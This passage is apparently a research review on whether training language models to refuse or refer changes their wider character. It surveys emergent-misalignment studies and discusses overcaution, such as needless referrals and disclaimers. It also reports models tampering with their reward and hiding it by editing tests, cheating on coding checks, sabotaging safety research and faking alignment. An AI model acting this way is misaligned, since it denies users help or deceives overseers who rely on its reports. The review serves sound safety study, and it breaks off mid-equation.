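# Does Training a Language Model to Be Cautious Change Its Broader Character?

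## Refusal and referral rules, and the worry that they reshape a model

Companies that sell large language models as assistants train them to be careful with certain requests. A model may decline to explain how to build a weapon, attach a warning to advice about medication, or tell a grieving person to see a therapist. Since 2024, researchers have found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can change how it acts on tasks far outside the training, which is called narrow-to-broad generalization. Those findings don't settle whether training a model to be cautious also changes it more broadly, or in which direction.

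Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a version of this worry in January 2026 in *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the values and behavior it wants Claude to have. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) imagine teaching Claude the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" and having it follow the rule even in unusual cases where a referral doesn't help the person. They warn that Claude could come to see itself as an entity that "cares more about covering myself than meeting the needs of the person" it is talking to.

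They offer this as their "present understanding" and cite no experiment for it. Joe Carlsmith, one of the two lead authors, was blunter in a talk at Yale Law School that March, speaking for himself and not the company. Carlsmith (2026) called the whole area "deeply under-studied" and said that none of the evidence is "remotely rigorous" by the standard high-stakes decisions need. His rough hypothesis is that a model, having learned from human writing, in effect infers what kind of person would give the answers it is trained on, and then behaves like that person elsewhere.

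Anthropic gives a slightly different version in a footnote to its announcement of the document, *Claude’s new constitution*. It grants that the rule "might be well-intentioned" and suggests that Claude could start to see itself as caring about "bureaucratic box-ticking" more than about helping. The two self-images lead to different predictions. A self-protective model has a motive to hide its mistakes, but one would expect a model that cares about box-ticking to simply add the required sentence, which would make it tiresome rather than evasive.

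Both versions of the example are aimed at defensive rules, meaning rules to refuse, hedge or refer that apply even where they don't serve the person asking. Such rules produce overcaution, where the model does one of these things when a fuller answer would have been appropriate. Askell and colleagues list many forms of overcaution, including needless disclaimers and help that Claude waters down without telling the user, and they treat it as a real downside rather than a safe fallback. They prefer to rely mostly on judgment and to explain the few rules they keep. The example is not an argument against sending people to professionals. Askell and colleagues want Claude always to point users to emergency services when a life is at risk, whatever the business deploying it has asked for. Claude also suggests professional help with personal struggles by default, though a user who only wants to vent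 can switch this off if there are no signs of risk. In its description of Claude's crisis support, Anthropic explains such referrals by saying that reducing isolation and making sure people feel heard help to stabilize someone in distress.

In the Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, a critic singles out the referral example as a place where Anthropic assumes that Claude has a character at all. The objection has some force against the wording but less against the prediction, which can be tested without mentioning a self. One could train a model on referrals in one kind of conversation and check whether its answers in other kinds become more self-protective.

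### How caution gets into a model

Developers first adjust a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it is good at predicting the next word or word fragment (a "token") in a huge body of writing. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples or rewards. Anthropic describes its own fine-tuning as the part of training that turns a predictive text model into an AI assistant.

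The simpler kind of fine-tuning uses example answers. Developers collect conversations, each with a user's message $x$ and a model answer $y$, and adjust the weights $\theta$ to make the example answers more probable. The quantity they minimize, the loss, is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything in the answer before it. The sum runs over the answer only. The model reads the user's message but gets no training in writing such messages, a set-up that Soligo (2025) lists as standard for his own experiments on narrow fine-tuning. Those experiments are cheap. He worked with models of 0.5 to 32 billion weights on a single graphics processor, for anything from a few minutes to an hour, and in some runs trained only low-rank adapters, small added matrices that alter the model's behavior while its original weights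 stay fixed.

The formula has no term for the reason behind an answer. If the examples all send sad people to a therapist, training can lower the loss by teaching the model to refer people who are sad, or anyone who asks a personal question. It can also shift a more general disposition that produces referrals. These possibilities fit the examples about equally well and lead to different answers only on questions the examples don't include. The dispute over cautious training is about which of them a model actually learns.

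The other common method is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be a person or a second model that has learned to imitate people's preferences. This process can produce a referral habit even if nobody wrote a rule. Suppose graders comparing two replies to an unhappy message slightly prefer the one that mentions a therapist, because it looks responsible. If they do this in every such conversation, even when the person already has a therapist, training pushes the model to mention one every time.

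Anthropic uses both methods. Speaking with Alan Rozenshtein and Kevin Frazier on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (2026), Amanda Askell, the primary author of Claude's constitution, discussed the constitution's use in supervised learning (the example-answer kind) and in reinforcement learning. Claude models write much of the training material. They use the constitution to generate conversations, suitable answers and rankings of possible answers, which Anthropic then uses to train later models. For conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic rewards "appropriate" answers. It bases this standard on human preference data and on data reflecting its own thinking about Claude's ideal character, with advice from in-house experts.

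Some of a model's caution comes from outside its training. Anthropic gives Claude written instructions at the start of each conversation on its app (the "system prompt") and runs a separate small model that triggers a crisis banner when a conversation turns to self-harm. Businesses that build on Claude can add their own instructions, and Askell and colleagues accept Claude following one that reads "Don't discuss emotionally difficult topics with people." Such an instruction doesn't change the model's weights and stops applying when someone deletes it. The worry about character concerns rules learned in training, which does change the weights.

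Refusals, disclaimers and referrals are easy to confuse. A refusal withholds the answer, a disclaimer states the model's own limits, and a referral sends the person to someone else. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) explicitly separates the last two, counting "I am not qualified to give medical advice" as a disclaimer but not a suggestion to consult a physician. The distinction matters for what a model might learn about itself, because a disclaimer is directly about the model, while a referral is, at least on its face, about what the other person needs.

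### How common referral is

Language models now almost always recommend professional help when lay people ask about mental health. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models from eight developers on 19 invented cases. They wrote each case in three voices: a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a loved one, and the patient. They paired each version with five questions and ran every prompt three times per model, with no system prompt, which produced 35,055 answers. According to a language model used to grade the answers, 85% recommended consulting a professional, but only 11% included a disclaimer that the model was not qualified to give medical advice.

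Models gave a referral in 95% of answers to caregivers and patients and 66% of answers to clinicians. The gap was wide for some models. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, gave a referral 86% of the time when a patient was writing and 18% when a clinician was. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates were nearly the same, at 94% and 93%, which is closer to how a model following a fixed rule would behave.

The true referral rate may be lower than these figures, nearer three quarters. In a test sample of 200 answers, human coders found a referral in 74% and the judge found one in 85%, and two coders reading the same answer agreed only 77% of the time. The voices also differed in more than the speaker's role. The clinician's version named the diagnosis in clipped chart language, while the patient's was misspelled and described symptoms. Most importantly, a high referral rate doesn't show that the models were overcautious,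 because 17 of the 19 cases described conditions for which treatment was reasonable to consider, and Flathers and colleagues deliberately set no standard of correct answers.

One of the audit's findings comes closer to overcaution. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that the US regulator has approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked an open question about what they would recommend, the models named it in 92% of answers to clinicians but only 18% of answers to patients. They had the information, because they named it in 79% of answers to patients who asked specifically about medication. When answers to caregivers and patients named the drug, they usually mentioned a prescriber (191 of 265 mentions) and almost never a dose (4 of 265). It is hard to tell from the answers alone whether this is prudence or self-protection, and the audit was not designed to trace either to training.

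Refusal is different from referral. Anthropic measured a refusal rate of 0.075% for Claude Opus 4.5 on harmless requests about suicide and self-harm, such as questions about prevention research. The same model referred patients 86% of the time in the audit. The prompts differed, so the two rates aren't exactly comparable, but a model that refers patients most of the time can evidently still refuse very rarely. Evidence about training on refusals therefore doesn't automatically apply to training on referrals.

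### What might spread

The claim that cautious training "transfers" can mean at least three things, which an invented example helps to distinguish. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on several thousand conversations that follow a "therapist rule", under which the model tells any user who mentions sadness, stress or grief to see a therapist, whatever they asked for. In one conversation, a man whose dog has just died asks for a few lines to read when he buries her. The example answer tells him that grief can be hard and that a therapist could help, but it doesn't include any lines to read.

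Caution spreads when a model fine-tuned to refuse or refer in one domain starts doing so in others. Suppose a tenant asks whether her landlord may keep her deposit over a scuffed wall. Before the fine-tuning, the model would have explained the usual position on wear and tear. Now it only tells her to consult a lawyer.

Spread to character means that the model becomes more self-protective, evasive or indifferent in general, even where there is nobody to refer anyone to. Suppose a user points out that a spreadsheet formula the model wrote counts some sales twice. The model replies that results can vary with the data and never admits that the formula was wrong. The training conversations didn't involve spreadsheets or mistakes, but the motive in both situations is to avoid blame. Askell and colleagues describe this kind of change.

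Spread to misalignment means that the model becomes deceptive, hostile or power-seeking. For example, a model working on its own inside a company's computer systems might fail a safety check, edit the log to show that it passed, and tell the engineers that nothing is wrong.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. The tenant's answer doesn't require a self-image, because a model could have learned only that personal-sounding questions end in a referral, and it might still be frank about its own errors. So if an experiment showed that models under the therapist rule send more people to lawyers, it would establish that caution spreads, but it would not test the claim in the constitution. Conversely, a model could become evasive about its mistakes without referring anyone more often, and a test that counted only referrals and refusals would miss the change.

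Florian Dietz asked on a forum whether anyone had checked refusal training for an effect like emergent misalignment, the finding (in the summary that Willison (2025) quotes) that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on unrelated topics. Dietz suggested that a model learns whatever most easily satisfies the training, and that a broad idea like "be evil" is presumably easier to learn than a narrow one like "write bad code". Refusal training is meant to stop a model from cooperating with harmful requests, but by the same reasoning it might strengthen "oppose the user", "lie to the user" or "evade the question", since each of these would also produce refusals. A more evasive model would be a case of spread to character, and a model that lied more would be a case of spread to misalignment.

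Dietz thought that if refusal training can make a model worse in other respects, safety results from a version that refuses less may not hold for the version the public uses. Anthropic had reported running some evaluations of Claude 3 on such a version of its largest model. Dietz noted that the company had also tested a model close to the final release, with harmlessness training, but he could not tell how heavily it had trained that model to refuse.

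He proposed writing test questions for each suspected concept and putting them to an ordinary model, a deployed model with refusal training, and a third model with far more of it. If opposition to users rose with the amount of refusal training, that would be a warning sign. The design lacks a matched control, a model fine-tuned on the same prompts with acceptable answers. Without one, a change in the heavily trained model could come from the amount of extra training rather than the refusals.

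## Emergent misalignment from insecure code and bad advice

Dietz's question about refusal training came out of the insecure-code experiment that gave emergent misalignment its name. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o and described it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They first released the finding in February 2025, and it surprised even specialists. Whether cautious training could have a similar effect depends on what in the data caused the misalignment, so the experiment's controls matter as much as its main result.

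### The insecure-code experiment

The training set contained 6,000 requests for help with code. Each answer consisted only of code and contained an undisclosed security hole. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file. The code copies it and then gives every account on the computer permission to read, change and run the copy. Betley and colleagues removed comments and any mention of security so that nothing in the conversation hinted at the flaw. They report in the *Peer Review File*, which *Nature* published with the article, that the words "kill" and "exploit" never occur in the data.

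After the fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote insecure code in response to more than 80% of new coding requests, as expected. The team then asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to make a quick buck. It suggested that a bored user search the medicine cabinet for expired drugs that might make them feel woozy, and that a user who had had enough of their husband hire a hitman.

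The researchers measured the rate of misaligned answers by asking each question repeatedly and having an ordinary copy of GPT-4o score every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. They discarded answers that scored 50 or less for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time after the fine-tuning, compared with 0% before. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a later model, and close to zero for weaker models.

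These rates depend heavily on the questions. The team had picked the eight questions after the fact because they brought out interesting behavior. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate for GPT-4o was only 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. When a referee raised the same problem, Betley and colleagues replied that the exact figure is not that important, because they mainly wanted to show that the effect exists. That is a fair answer, but it means the 20% can't be used as a benchmark for other kinds of training.

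When the team asked for answers formatted as Python code, the rate of misaligned answers rose, and even models that had seemed unaffected gave some. A test that looks nothing like the training data can therefore miss such a change.

### What each control rules out

A model fine-tuned on secure code didn't change in this way, so the cause wasn't fine-tuning itself or the habit of answering only in code. But Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the secure and insecure datasets share fewer than 5% of their prompts, so the secure-code model isn't a strictly matched control.

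A more revealing control kept the insecure code but changed the request, so that the user explicitly asked for code with vulnerabilities, for example to use in teaching. The model trained on this data did not become broadly misaligned. The insecure code alone is therefore not enough to produce the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the assistant appears to have. The assistant looks malicious when it slips a security hole into the work of someone who asked for help, but not when it gives the same code to a teacher who wants it.

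One referee thought that this read too much into the result, because the request for teaching material might simply be a strong cue that overrides the generalization, without the model perceiving any deception in the other case. The team answered in the *Peer Review File* by pointing to later experiments with bad advice and to studies of models' internal features. The objection still has some merit, because a model could have learned to write insecure code whenever someone asks for it, and none of the eight test questions includes such a request. The control shows that the request matters, but not whether the model inferred a motive from it or learned it as a condition.

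The third control tests whether fine-tuning had only weakened GPT-4o's safety training. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests, and it did so without showing the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code models usually still refused harmful requests but gave harmful answers to harmless ones. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, the insecure-code model refused 98.1% of the harmful requests in a standard test, and the secure-code model refused 99.0%.

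The same referee argued to the end that earlier work on refusal already explained the finding. If a single direction in a model's internal activity governs refusal, then narrow training could weaken refusal everywhere. But refusal hardly changed, which is evidence against this explanation. The refusal rate is also a poor guide to the rest of a model's behavior, because a model can refuse nearly every harmful request and still recommend a hitman. However, the control moved the model only toward compliance, and no model in the experiment got extra training in refusing.

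### Wrong advice in eight subjects

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used ordinary advice to test whether insecure code was a special case. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote a set of correct answers, a set of obviously wrong answers and a set of subtly wrong answers. Because the questions came from the same pool, the correct answers serve as a matched control, which the code experiment lacked.

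Every set of wrong answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and more so than insecure code did. None of the sets of correct answers had this effect. For example, after training on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model suggested that a user who needed cash quickly rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money. Wang and colleagues used a stricter definition of misalignment than the original study, counting an answer only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control humans or promoted something illegal or unethical. A wish for more power did not count by itself.

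Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Part of the gap may come from the grading, because models trained on obvious errors more often gave absurd or satirical answers, which the grader excluded as incoherent. Either way, the training answers didn't have to look outrageous to cause misalignment. This matters for defensive rules, which also produce answers that look respectable. But if the harm in the wrong advice causes the misalignment, the two kinds of answers are alike only in appearance. These experiments never separated an answer's harmfulness from its failure to help, so they don't show whether this is the case.

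Emergent misalignment also appeared with reinforcement learning, which is relevant because referral habits can come from that kind of training as well as from example answers. The OpenAI team trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, using a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers on code, health, law and car maintenance. Several of the models became misaligned, even though a reward is just a number and contains no text whose malicious tone they could copy. The change was larger in a helpful-only model, which is trained to comply with every request and used in research.

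When models were trained on example answers, by contrast, prior safety training made little difference. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model, which had been trained only to predict text. The effect therefore doesn't require safety training, even if safety training sometimes changes its size.

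Misalignment can emerge even when only some of the training examples are bad. Wang and colleagues varied the proportion of incorrect answers in training sets of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but with code it took 75%. A company's defensive answers would be a small part of a model's training, and these results suggest that the share needed to produce an effect varies a good deal with the subject.

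The broad change also partly resembled the narrow training. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, whereas those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. If cautious training also has a broad effect, that effect might resemble caution in some way, and a test with questions only about ruling the world would probably miss it.

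### Undoing the change

Wang and colleagues then took the GPT-4o model they had fine-tuned on insecure code and tried to reverse the damage by training it further on good examples. About 120 examples of secure code brought its misalignment score down to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, worked nearly as well, bringing the score to 0.5% after the same number of training steps.

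The repair was incomplete. On a wider range of tests, some bad behaviors remained above their original level even after five times as much retraining. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so retraining on a different subject seems to have suppressed the broad change without fully removing the original tendency. Still, the reversal was easy. Companies train cautious answers alongside many ordinary ones, and if any change in character from cautious training were as easy to reverse, the ordinary answers might well cancel it.

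Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give a reason to be careful with that inference. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, and then on the risky advice again. In their first runs, 40 safe examples were enough to sharply reduce misalignment. More surprisingly, the model then stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice, as if the safe training had made it resistant.

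The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again, so the apparent immunity came at least partly from this superficial difference. They go further in their abstract and say that the rapid realignment itself largely disappears. The rest of the paper fits this claim less well, since the caption to the length-matched result still describes realignment soon afterwards. It is safer to conclude that length distorted the results than that models don't recover quickly.

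This result comes from one model and one main dataset, so it doesn't overturn OpenAI's finding. But it makes the recovery on health advice harder to interpret, because health advice differs from code in form as well as in quality. Tests of cautious training will face the same difficulty, since a referral like "please see a therapist" is usually much shorter than the answer it replaces. A fair control would have to match the referrals in length, or the experiment might measure the effect of brevity rather than caution.

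### How well the effect holds up

Schreiber and Goldstein doubt that emergent misalignment is as general as the early papers suggested. They fine-tuned 12 open models, from 4 to 671 billion weights, on secure and on insecure code, in most cases twice each with different random seeds. They then had the models complete 240 unfinished sentences. One of these has the speaker betrayed by someone they trusted. After secure code, a model called DeepSeek-V3.1 ended the friendship, and after insecure code it tracked the person down with a gun. (They describe the prompts as neutral, though "To avoid being shut down, I'm willing to" rather invites an unsettling ending.)

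Only 2 of the 12 models, both with more than 200 billion weights, did significantly worse after insecure code than after secure code in both runs. Three others did worse in only one run. Even GPT-4o showed a smaller effect than in the original study. It gave misaligned answers to the original eight questions 7.5% of the time after insecure code, compared with 0.2% after secure code.

They also argue that the effect comes from training for too long. They saved copies of each model during fine-tuning and looked for the last copy that did not differ significantly from its secure-code counterpart. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, this copy had already learned at least 90% of the insecure-coding skill. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, this copy came from step 8 of 40. OpenAI doesn't provide intermediate copies for GPT-4o, but training it at 3% of the default learning rate removed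 about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the skill.

Betley and colleagues had looked at the same question in a 32-billion-weight model and were doubtful that early stopping would help. In both studies the model starts to write insecure code before it becomes misaligned, and the disagreement is largely about whether the gap is long enough for early stopping to work. Schreiber and Goldstein argue convincingly that it often is, but an early-stopped copy that shows no significant difference may still differ a little. Also, under prompts designed to bring out bad behavior, the early-stopped version of one of their two consistently affected models behaved much like the fully trained one.

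Bad medical advice gave a very different result from insecure code. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on it, all 12 became misaligned. On average, this happened before the models were 40% of the way through learning the task, and no stopping point avoided it while keeping 90% of what the models had learned. The title *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* therefore fits the code results much better than the medical ones. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the difference to subject matter, since reckless advice to patients is already close to test questions about safety and harm. If so, some of the medical effect may not be very broad.

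Domingues and colleagues deal with that problem directly in EMERGE, a benchmark for comparing such experiments. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, which makes 104 combinations, and tested each for eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They removed every test item from the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the 13 datasets they also trained matched controls. If $r_b(M)$ is the rate of behavior $b$ in the original model $M$, and $r_b(M')$ is the rate after fine-tuning, they measure the shift as

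$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_b(M') - r_b(M)}{1 - r_b(M)}.$$

The denominator is the most the rate could have risen. A behavior that goes from 20% to 40% of answers has a shift of 0.25, and one that reaches 100% has a shift of 1. Averaged over behaviors, models and datasets, the shift was 0.233 for the harmful training sets and -0.023 for the controls. This difference is the clearest evidence that the content of the answers causes the change, because the questions were almost always the same in both and the test items covered different subjects from the training data.

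The models varied widely around the average, with a shift of 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and only 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models changed least, which is encouraging, although the fine-tuning method may have had less effect on Qwen3.8-27B because of its unusual architecture. Insecure code again caused little misalignment in these open models. It produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, but it raised discrimination by 0.18, which those questions would not have revealed.

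Some of the larger shifts should be interpreted with caution. Deception rose the most in nine of the 13 datasets, but it was already common before fine-tuning. In Gemma-4-31B it rose by about 12 percentage points from 70%, which the formula converts to a shift of more than 0.4. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once, and three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models changed category between runs, so the ranking of individual models is less certain than the gap between harmful and acceptable training.

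The two papers also report different results for model size. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medical advice. EMERGE shows no clear relation between size and susceptibility. Both findings could be right, because EMERGE's largest model has 70 billion weights and the correlation for code depends on models with more than 200 billion.

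Despite these disputes, the evidence for an effect is stronger for bad advice than for insecure code. Training on wrong or reckless answers to ordinary questions changes many models' behavior on other subjects, while training on acceptable answers to the same questions generally doesn't. Training on insecure code reliably has this effect only in some models, mostly very large ones. It is still hard to predict how much a given model will change, and percentages from different studies can't be compared.

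### Where a referral dataset would fit

Betley and colleagues write in the *Peer Review File* that every training set then known to cause emergent misalignment paired innocuous requests with harmful answers, or with answers that had negative associations, such as number sequences featuring 666. Conversations under the therapist rule also involve innocuous requests, like that of the man who wants some lines to read over his dog's grave. The answer he gets is unhelpful, but it isn't harmful in the way that a hidden security hole or a dangerous dose is, and nothing in it is false.

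In content, a referral dataset is closest to the correct advice in OpenAI's experiment, which caused no misalignment. Correct answers to 6,000 health questions very probably included some suggestions to see a doctor, whereas Wang and colleagues mention an obviously incorrect reply that tells a person never to see one. This makes appropriate referrals unlikely to cause emergent misalignment. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a referral replaces an answer, because then, as with the subtly wrong advice, someone asks for help and gets a plausible reply that doesn't provide it.

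The closest comparison to training a model to refuse is the opposite case, the model trained to accept harmful requests, which didn't become malicious. A refusal dataset could contain refusals of harmful requests, harmless ones or both, but only refusals of harmless requests are overcaution. Because the control involved harmful requests, its result doesn't carry over to a model that learns to refuse harmless ones, such as a tenant's question about her deposit.

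In any case, the tests would have trouble detecting the change that Anthropic describes. OpenAI's definition of misalignment leaves out answers that are undesirable but neither malicious nor illegal, so a model that blamed the data for its own spreadsheet error would pass. EMERGE counts a refusal as the aligned answer for four of its eight behaviors and excludes it from the calculation for the other four. A model that refused everything would therefore have excellent misalignment scores, although its refusals would show up in the refusal rates that Domingues and colleagues report separately.

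None of these studies trained a model on overcaution. Betley and colleagues used code, number sequences and compliance with harmful requests. Wang and colleagues used correct and incorrect answers, Schreiber and Goldstein added reckless medical advice, and Rao and colleagues worked mainly with risky and safe financial advice. Domingues and colleagues list 49 training sets from this literature, on subjects from car maintenance to aesthetic preferences. None is designed to teach a model to refuse harmless requests or refer people elsewhere instead of answering.

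## From sycophancy to reward tampering

Reward hacking is more like a needless referral than bad advice is. A model hacks its reward when it scores well in training without doing what the designers of the reward wanted. Its answers may be harmless, but they satisfy the grader and neglect the task, as some disclaimers do.

### The 2024 experiment

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic tested whether a model that learns mild reward hacking will go on to worse kinds it has never practiced. They used reinforcement learning to train a helpful-only model on a sequence of tasks that it could game. The first tasks rewarded sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. The model scored higher when its political opinions matched the user's, and then when it praised poor work. In a later task, it could earn its reward by altering a checklist of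 the steps in a job instead of doing the job.

The last setting was used only for testing. In it, the model could read and edit files that appeared to control its training, including the function that calculated its reward. After training on the full sequence, the model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials. In 7 of those, it also altered the code's tests to hide the change. A helpful-only model not trained on the sequence never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials.

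The tampering rate was therefore 0.14%, or about one trial in 730. That is very low, but it isn't chance, because the untrained model never tampered in 100,000 trials. This puts its rate below roughly 0.003% (with 95% confidence), so the training sequence raised the rate more than fortyfold. Wang and colleagues modestly describe the result as "some level of generalization", which seems right. The last step was also smaller than the title suggests, because the model had already been rewarded for editing a file it should have left alone.

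Denison and colleagues then retrained the model not to game the early tasks. This made reward tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it, and adding harmlessness training to the sequence didn't prevent it either. If rewarding a model for hedging changed its wider behavior in the same way, correcting the reward later might not fully reverse the change.

### Cheating on harmless tasks

The 2024 model learned by trial and error in settings designed to tempt it to cheat. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method, fine-tuning models on about a thousand example conversations. In each one, the assistant games the stated evaluation method on a small task, such as writing a poem or a simple function. For instance, if the user plans to count certain keywords, the assistant stuffs them into its answer. The researchers filtered out harmful examples.

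GPT-4.1 generalized from these examples to other ways of gaming its evaluation. It preferred a less knowledgeable grader when it could choose one, and when it could write its own reward function, it wrote one that gave it high marks. It also gave misaligned answers to about 12% of open questions like those Betley and colleagues had used, including fantasies about ruling as a dictator. Models trained on the same requests with honest answers did not change in this way, and the broad misalignment was weaker in smaller models. This experiment is a better comparison for cautious training than training on bad advice is, because examples such as a poem full of keywords are useless but not dangerous.

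Later in 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic used more realistic training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They chose coding tasks from the company's real training that a model could pass by cheating, for example by making the program exit before any test could fail. They first told the model about such tricks, either in the prompt or by training it on invented documents that described them. Once the model began to cheat regularly, its scores on tests of misalignment rose, although nothing in the training rewarded that. When the team asked it to work on the code for their own safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its private reasoning showed that it was pretending to share its developers' aims.

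These rates are much higher than in 2024, but they don't carry over reliably to other models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. Their controls went through the same reinforcement learning with the cheats disabled. When the prompt described the tricks and told the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat under most settings. When the models learned about the tricks only from documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat but the two GPT-OSS models did not.

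Misalignment was less consistent than cheating. The most affected of the models that had learned from documents alone, a version of Olmo with 7 billion weights, had an average misalignment rate of 12.8% over six tests. Most of that came from one test, in which the model could frame a colleague and did so 65% of the time. Its rate on each of the other five was at most 5.5%. The control had also become more misaligned, so it is less clear how much of the 12.8% came from cheating. Golechha and colleagues also found that the documents about cheating raised misalignment in two models before any reinforcement learning, which the Anthropic team had not seen in its own models.

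Framing someone else, as in the test with the colleague, is closer to the self-protective character that Askell and colleagues worry about than wishing for world domination is. But it is still very different from padding an answer with disclaimers, and these models had learned to cheat on code.

OpenAI's own experiment found milder effects. Wang and colleagues compared two copies of a model in the o3-mini family that were trained on the same programming tasks. One was trained with a weak grader that didn't detect changes to the tests, and by the end of training it cheated about 80% of the time. The other had a stricter grader and rarely tried to cheat. Both scored 0% for misalignment on the main questions, but on narrower tests the cheating model was more likely to state answers it could only have obtained with tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks that reduced efficiency. GPT-4o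 changed in the same two ways after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of cheating, and it also made up more facts about events that happened after its training data ended.

Part of what spread in OpenAI's models was thus false confidence, which is almost the opposite of hedging. A grader that can't distinguish real results from invented ones rewards confident claims, while one that penalizes every error but not empty answers would push a model toward hedging. So even if models trained with these two graders both learned to produce whatever scores well, they might seem quite different to a user.

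A model may not have to cheat to become misaligned. *Reinforcement Learning Amplifies Emergent Misalignment from Harmless Rewards* (Jørgenvåg, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), as described in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026), found that plausibly harmless reward signals were enough to cause misalignment in open models when a language model graded the answers. The effect was stronger than that of fine-tuning on a matched set of example answers, but it appeared only after a short warm-up on examples had given the reinforcement learning something to build on. This weakens the assumption that only rewards for harmful behavior cause misalignment, but it doesn't show that every harmless reward is risky. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, which covers 11 models and three training environments, even the effect of earlier safety training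 reversed from one environment to another.

### Learning what the grader wants

One explanation for these results is that the model learns to treat its grader as separate from the task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls this a "transferable meta-strategy". Inserting keywords may not help on a new task, but a model that has learned to work out what the grader checks can do this with any grader. The 2024 result fits this explanation, since a checklist, a reward function and a user who likes flattery all determine the model's score.

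The alternative is that the model picks up a set of tricks. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, distinguish a model that always skips difficult tests out of habit from one that acts on a belief about what its grader rewards. They call the second reward-seeking and measure it by changing the belief. They fine-tune two copies of a model on invented articles and papers. In one copy's documents the grader rewards some feature $f$, such as a compact way of writing loops in code, and the developer prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents have the two preferences swapped. The measure is

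$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where each term is how often a copy uses $f$, $G$ stands for the grader's supposed preference and $D$ for the developer's. A model that always sides with the grader has a gap of 100 points, and one that always sides with the developer has a gap of minus 100.

In OpenAI's o3, the gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. When the documents set the developer against the user, with no grader involved, the average gap stayed near zero, so the model had not simply become more obedient to authority in general. A version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to reward hack had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed far less in a reward-hacking version of Kimi K2.5, so learning to cheat doesn't always produce a strong interest in the grader.

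The belief also affected honesty. One test required the model to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, then gave it a task that needed the tool. Whether o3 kept this promise depended on what it thought the grader rewarded, much more so in a late version than in an early one. OpenAI has separately found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task was graded or overseen as this kind of training went on. These results are good evidence that some models learn about graders in general, but they don't show that this knowledge caused the sabotage in Anthropic's study.

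### When caution earns the reward

A grader can also reward caution in a misguided way, as when human graders favor any reply that mentions a therapist. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a reward with this kind of flaw. They trained versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts images, to answer harmless questions about pictures and refuse risky ones. Their simplest reward checked little more than whether a reply contained a refusal phrase such as "I cannot". The model gained 3 points for refusing a risky question and lost 3 for answering it. It gained 1.5 points for answering a harmless question and lost 1.5 for refusing it.

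These numbers look sensible until the model is unsure. If it thinks there is a probability $p$ that a question is risky, refusing has the higher expected reward when

$$3p - 1.5(1-p) > -3p + 1.5(1-p),$$

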